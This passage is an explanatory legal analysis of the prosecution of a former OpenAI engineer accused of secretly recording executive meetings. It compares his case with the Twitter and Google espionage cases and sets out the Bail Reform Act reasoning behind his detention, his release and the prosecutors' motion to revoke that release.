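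A federal appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions in December 2024. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors should have brought the false-records charge in Seattle, where he gave FBI agents a fake invoice. That appeal did not challenge his conviction for acting as a foreign agent.

The FBI also had far more time to investigate the Twitter case. Abouammo's dealings with Asaker took place in 2014 and 2015, and agents arrested him in November 2019. They arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI found the television device, so the lack of a foreign-agent charge against him is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be after four years of investigation.

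#### Linwei Ding and Google

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's AI secrets, finding him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. District Judge Vince Chhabria presided over the trial, and the U.S. Department of Justice described the outcome as a victory for American innovation.

Ding, a Chinese citizen, had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal online account in 2022 and 2023. He pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. The documents described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models, so prosecutors could show the jury specific documents and ask engineers to explain why each was secret and valuable. This would be harder to do with spoken remarks from a meeting, though a transcript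 or the photographed partnership document might be easier to use.

Ding's lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could see the documents, so the company had not really treated them as secrets. Alfozan's lawyers could make a similar argument, since he apparently got into the executive conference room without much trouble. But an owner only has to take reasonable steps to protect a secret, and OpenAI could reply that it restricted bookings and kept most employees out of the meetings.

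The evidence about Ding's purpose is the more useful comparison. While he still worked at Google, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power.

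Ding's own words connected the technology to a benefit for China, so prosecutors did not need to show that a Chinese official had ordered the theft. Similar evidence is probably the most realistic basis for an economic espionage charge against Alfozan. A message offering OpenAI's plans to a Saudi state company could be enough, even if nobody had asked for them. Alfozan's public remarks about taking skills home are much weaker evidence, because he was talking about expertise, while Ding was offering to reproduce technology he had copied.

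The charges against Ding also grew. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors added economic espionage 11 months later. If they find similar evidence about Alfozan, they could add that charge in his case too.

After the verdict, US Attorney Craig Missakian said the jury had shown that "the theft of this valuable technology will not go unpunished", according to the US Department of Justice. He had used much the same language about Alfozan's arrest.

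Prosecutors do not always charge economic espionage when a case has a foreign connection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) of Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali charges conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction. Prosecutors say the three took secrets from Google and other technology companies and moved some of them to Iran. Taking secrets to a country is different from taking them for its government, so if Alfozan had flown to Riyadh with the recordings on his laptop, that would not by itself show he took them for the Saudi government.

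## Should he be held in jail until trial?

Alfozan should probably not be held in jail until trial, although the decision is close. US law favours release before trial, and a judge can use an ankle monitor, a bond and travel limits to make it harder for a defendant to flee. But Alfozan has family, money and a helpful government in a country that has no treaty obligation to send him back. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail in October and ordered his release in November.

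The public knows about the recordings because prosecutors had to give a judge reasons to keep Alfozan in jail. Prosecutors can often keep much of their evidence out of public view until trial.

### What does the law require?

Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984 (18 U.S.C. § 3142), a federal judge can jail a defendant before trial only if no set of release conditions will "reasonably assure" that he comes to court and that other people are safe. Otherwise, the judge must release him on the least restrictive conditions that would provide that assurance.

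"Reasonably assure" does not mean guarantee. Almost any defendant could run away, so a judge who insisted on certainty would release hardly anyone.

Section 3142(g) tells judges what to consider:

- the nature and circumstances of the offence
- the weight of the evidence
- the defendant's history and characteristics, including family, work, money, length of residence, community ties and any criminal record
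- the danger that release would pose to other people

Prosecutors have argued that Alfozan would flee. The reported arguments have included little about whether he is dangerous. Prosecutors can seek detention based on danger alone only for certain crimes, such as violent offences and serious drug offences, and the interception charge is not one of them.

That also gives them a lower standard of proof. To jail someone as dangerous, a judge needs "clear and convincing evidence". To jail Alfozan as a flight risk, prosecutors only have to show that, more likely than not, no available conditions would reasonably assure his return. They do not have to show that he would probably run if released without conditions.

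The federal appeals court for California applied this standard to the risk of flight in *United States v. Motamedi*, the 1985 decision that also ranked the weight of the evidence as the least important factor. Motamedi, an Iranian citizen and lawful permanent resident, was accused of illegally exporting military equipment to Iran. The appeals court reversed a district judge's order to hold him until trial. It said judges could consider a defendant's foreign citizenship, but that Motamedi's was not decisive in his case. It also said judges should resolve doubts about release in the defendant's favour.

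The decision helps Alfozan, who is also a permanent resident and a citizen of a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States, because it prevents prosecutors from winning on his nationality alone. It helps him less with the Saudi government's offers of money, which are specific to his case.

### Why did Tse keep him in jail in October?

In their October memo, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan had "little incentive to remain in the United States" and had been "mere days" from leaving, according to ABC News. His lawyers proposed confining him to his family's home in the San Francisco suburbs. He would wear a GPS tracker, give up his passport and accept limits on travel.

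After an hour-long hearing on 19 October, Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In *OpenAI bugging case comes to court*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back." Tse added that this made it "a bigger case".

The Saudi consulate's offer to pay the bond appears to have hurt Alfozan more than it helped. Its letter set no limit, and Tse asked whether the consulate would still pay if he set the bond at $10 million. "Seems like a blank check," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post.

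His objection makes sense because a bond works by giving the defendant something to lose. If a foreign government pays, the defendant can leave without losing his own money, however high the bond is. The Bail Reform Act allows a judge to ask where bail money comes from, and requires the judge to refuse property that, because of its source, will not reasonably assure the defendant's return.

Press accounts differ on who would have backed the October offer. Oreskovic describes a $1 million bond that the Saudi government offered to guarantee, while EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) describes an offer to secure the bond with Alfozan's own assets and consular backing. Both could be right if he pledged $1 million and the consulate promised to cover whatever the court required. Either way, the $1 million did not reassure Tse, because he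 thought Alfozan "potentially has access to much greater wealth".

At least one Saudi defendant has fled after his government helped with bail. In June 2017 Abdulrahman Sameer Noorah, a student charged in a fatal hit-and-run in Oregon, removed his ankle monitor and disappeared about two weeks before his trial. The Saudi consulate had provided $100,000 towards his bail, and he later turned up in Saudi Arabia. Ankle monitors and bail money from a consulate therefore don't always prevent flight, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

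The Saudi government has also offered bail money for other citizens accused of ordinary crimes, which makes the consulate's letter weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia saw Alfozan as a valuable agent. In Missouri it put up $2 million for Ziyad Abid, a former student accused of hiring his roommate to kill a bar owner, according to Emirates 24/7's *Saudi man denied bond after $2M posted by govt*. The judge still refused to release Abid, because he had lost his student visa and the US government might deport him. That reasoning would not apply in the same way to Alfozan, who has permanent residence.

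### How likely is he to flee?

#### The flight on 12 October

Prosecutors say Alfozan had booked one-way tickets from San Francisco to Saudi Arabia through Istanbul for himself, his wife and their three-month-old son. His lawyers said the family planned to spend his paternity leave of about two months there and then come home.

The one-way tickets are weak evidence that he meant to stay away. His lawyers counted 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021, and 96 (70%) were one-way. They said he liked to keep his plans flexible because of work. The count shows he often bought one-way tickets, but not that he always came back soon afterwards. Someone who books each leg of a trip separately would also have many one-way tickets. It would be more useful to know how he booked his earlier trips to Saudi Arabia.

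The "Riyadh tasks" note that investigators found is better evidence for the prosecutors. It listed finding an apartment and a job for his wife, which a family would hardly need for two months of leave. However, his lawyers said he also had a US citizenship interview due in November. He might have wanted to live in Riyadh and hold an American passport, or he might not have decided. Planning to move abroad would have been legal, and it doesn't necessarily mean he would flee to avoid a trial.

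#### His wife and son's departure

Alfozan's wife and son left the United States the day after his arrest. They seem to have had two sets of tickets besides the ones for 12 October, though some reports treat the two sets as one. Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets, but that flight was cancelled. A Saudi military official then booked them one-way business-class seats to Qatar, according to 凤凰网's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

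The defence says the official is married to the wife's sister, and that the wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return to support her husband. If the official is a relative, the second booking looks much more innocent, because people do buy tickets for relatives in trouble. The family tie does not explain why the Saudi government paid for the first. The details of the visa problem are not public, but she may find it hard to return because of it.

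Where Alfozan's wife is now matters more to the risk of flight than why she went abroad. Judges look at family ties because people tend to stay near their families. Before the arrest, his wife and baby lived with him in California. If they are still abroad, he would have to stay away from them to face trial, and could join them by fleeing.

#### Saudi Arabia's lack of an extradition treaty

The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so it could not compel the kingdom to return him. Ali Alzabarah, the former Twitter engineer, left for Saudi Arabia in 2015 and has never stood trial. The lack of a treaty gives a defendant more reason to flee, and if a judge wrongly releases someone who does, the mistake is almost impossible to correct. But the same is true of every Saudi citizen in an American court, and under *Motamedi* judges cannot jail a defendant for that reason alone.

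#### What he did before his arrest

Alfozan stayed in San Francisco after OpenAI found the television device on 30 September, though he may not have known about the discovery at first. By 6 October he knew that things were missing from his bag, including, according to the FBI, a recorder. He was still in the city when agents arrested him three days later.

This is one of the better points in his favour, since a frightened man with a Saudi passport and some money could have taken an earlier flight. It is not conclusive, because he already had seats on a flight that left within a week, and changing them might have drawn attention. He may also have thought that OpenAI had not worked out whose recorder it was. He now faces a criminal charge and knows much more about the evidence, so his calm in early October does not reliably predict what he would do in December.

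#### What he would lose

In October his lawyers wrote that his "home, his career, and his community" were in the Bay Area. He has lived in the United States for 15 years, and 46 people wrote letters supporting his release.

Some of these ties have weakened. OpenAI dismissed him, so he has presumably lost the stock he was waiting for, and few AI companies would hire him while the charge is pending. The case will probably also delay his citizenship application. Prosecutors could fairly argue that a job in Riyadh looks better to him now than it did in September. His strongest remaining reasons to stay are that he wants to clear his name, that friends have promised money for him, and that running would make him a fugitive who could never safely return.

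### Why did Tse release him in November?

On 24 November Tse granted the release motion David Rizk had filed the week before. Tse set bond at $1 million, ordered Alfozan to wear an ankle monitor and barred him from leaving Northern California. Alfozan must pay $500,000, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle.

| | 19 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
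| Ruling | Jail until trial | Release on conditions |
| Money behind the bond | Alfozan's assets and an open-ended offer from the Saudi consulate | $500,000 from Alfozan; three friends guarantee the other $500,000 |
| Trial date | None | 20 January 2027 |
| Recorded speech disclosed by prosecutors | None | Hundreds of audio files |

Tse's "no spy story" remark suggests that he gave weight to how limited the case still was. The charge was the same in October, so his view of what might lie behind it had changed. At the October hearing he had a new memo that called the matter a national security concern and warned that the investigation "may result in additional serious charges", Al-Monitor reported. Five weeks later prosecutors had added no charge of spying or theft and, according to Rizk, had found no new evidence for one.

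A lack of evidence of spying bears indirectly on whether Alfozan would flee. If he had worked for the Saudi government, it would have a strong reason and the means to get him out before he could talk to investigators. He would also face a much longer sentence. If he acted alone, the Saudi government has less to fear from a trial and may offer him only the ordinary help it gives its citizens.

The new bond probably mattered as well, although press accounts of the ruling put more weight on the lack of a spying case. None of its reported terms relies on the consulate, which deals with Tse's complaint about a blank cheque. Losing his own $500,000, about 16 months of his last reported salary at OpenAI, would hurt Alfozan but might not stop someone facing prison from running. If he ran, though, his three friends could also owe a total of $500,000, and many people who would abandon their own money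 would hesitate to leave friends with that debt.

This protection has a gap, because a government willing to pay any bond could also repay Alfozan and his friends after he fled. Tse cannot prevent that, but prosecutors are not known to have evidence that anyone has offered to do so.

The other conditions would delay an escape more than prevent it. An ankle monitor alerts officers when its wearer removes it or goes somewhere forbidden, but it cannot physically stop him. The area where he may travel also includes San Francisco's international airport. He would struggle to board an ordinary flight without a passport. The defence offered in October to surrender his passport, and judges usually require this of defendants who might go abroad, but press reports of the November order do not mention it. Even if he surrendered it, a consulate could issue him new travel documents.

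The trial date should also have favored releasing him. In October, Tse was deciding whether to jail Alfozan for an unknown period. By late November the trial was eight weeks away, so officers would have to watch him for a shorter time. Alfozan had also asked for a speedy trial, which is mild evidence that he intended to be there.

### Do the recordings make flight more likely?

The audio files make it somewhat more likely that he planned to run, but they do not prove it. Tse had the prosecutors' description of the files when he ordered the release.

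The files strengthen the case against Alfozan, and a defendant who expects to lose has more reason to flee. But *Motamedi* ranks the strength of the evidence as the least important factor. The maximum sentence for interception is five years, and first-time offenders usually get less. Many people would rather serve a short prison term than never see the United States again.

The dates of the files weaken one of the defence's October arguments. Alfozan's lawyers said he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the recorder was allegedly installed, so the trip could not have been an escape. That means he bought them by about 13 September. At the time of that argument, prosecutors had publicly described only the television device, but they now say the recordings began on 8 September. Alfozan could therefore have bought the tickets a few days after the recording started. The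 exact purchase date is not public, and parents often plan such a trip months before they pay for it.

The recordings could also lead to more serious charges. Prosecutors wrote in October that Alfozan might have wanted to "enrich himself", to help a foreign government "or both", and that his conduct was criminal either way. A charge of stealing trade secrets would double the maximum sentence to ten years. If he expects that charge, he has a reason to leave before prosecutors file it. But a judge should not give this too much weight, because prosecutors could then keep almost anyone in jail by promising more charges.

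### What happened after the ruling?

On 25 November, the day Alfozan was due to leave jail, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release order. He left jail around Thanksgiving (26 November).

Prosecutors are not reported to have accused him of breaking the conditions of his release, though the word "revoke" can suggest that. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3145, they can ask a district judge to overturn a magistrate judge's release order simply because they think it was wrong. If Tse were a district judge, as Al-Monitor calls him, prosecutors would have had to go to the appeals court.

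The district judge looks at the evidence afresh and does not have to defer to Tse, so the judge can reach a different decision even if Tse made no obvious mistake. The judge can leave the order in place, tighten the conditions or send Alfozan back to jail, and the losing side can then appeal.

The motion relies on Alfozan's reasons to leave. Prosecutors wrote that he was "disincentivized to stay" in the country, "equally now as he was" when Tse first detained him, according to KQED. They have a point, since his ties to Saudi Arabia and the lack of an extradition treaty had not changed. But they left out the friends' guarantees and the trial date, which were new. Under the Bail Reform Act, the judge has to decide whether conditions can control the risk, so a defendant with strong reasons to leave can still be safe to release.

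Alfozan's lawyer says he has fully complied with the terms of his release and is not a flight risk, according to Focal News. Compliance is weak evidence that he will stay, because he had been out for about a week and someone planning to run would probably follow the rules until the day he left.

The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 1 p.m. on Thursday 3 December. News outlets do not appear to have reported the outcome by 5 December, so it is unclear whether Alfozan is still free. Reports before the hearing did not name the judge, who was presumably Vince Chhabria, the district judge in charge of the case.

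At a hearing on 17 November, Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). At the December hearing, the trial was 48 days away. Alfozan had already spent about 47 days in jail, so jailing him again until trial would roughly double the time he had served without a conviction. If a jury convicts him, his days in jail before trial would normally count towards his sentence.

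The trial could still be delayed. Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports, according to Constantin, who cites Courthouse News and TokenPost. The two sides were also arguing over a defence plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Prosecutors' reasons are not public, but OpenAI would have an obvious reason to object to putting its confidential meetings into a competitor's product. The defence has more than 160 hours of audio, which would take one person at least four working weeks to review without AI. New charges would probably cause a longer delay, and if the trial were delayed by many months, a judge would have to reconsider whether an ankle monitor and money from three friends were enough.
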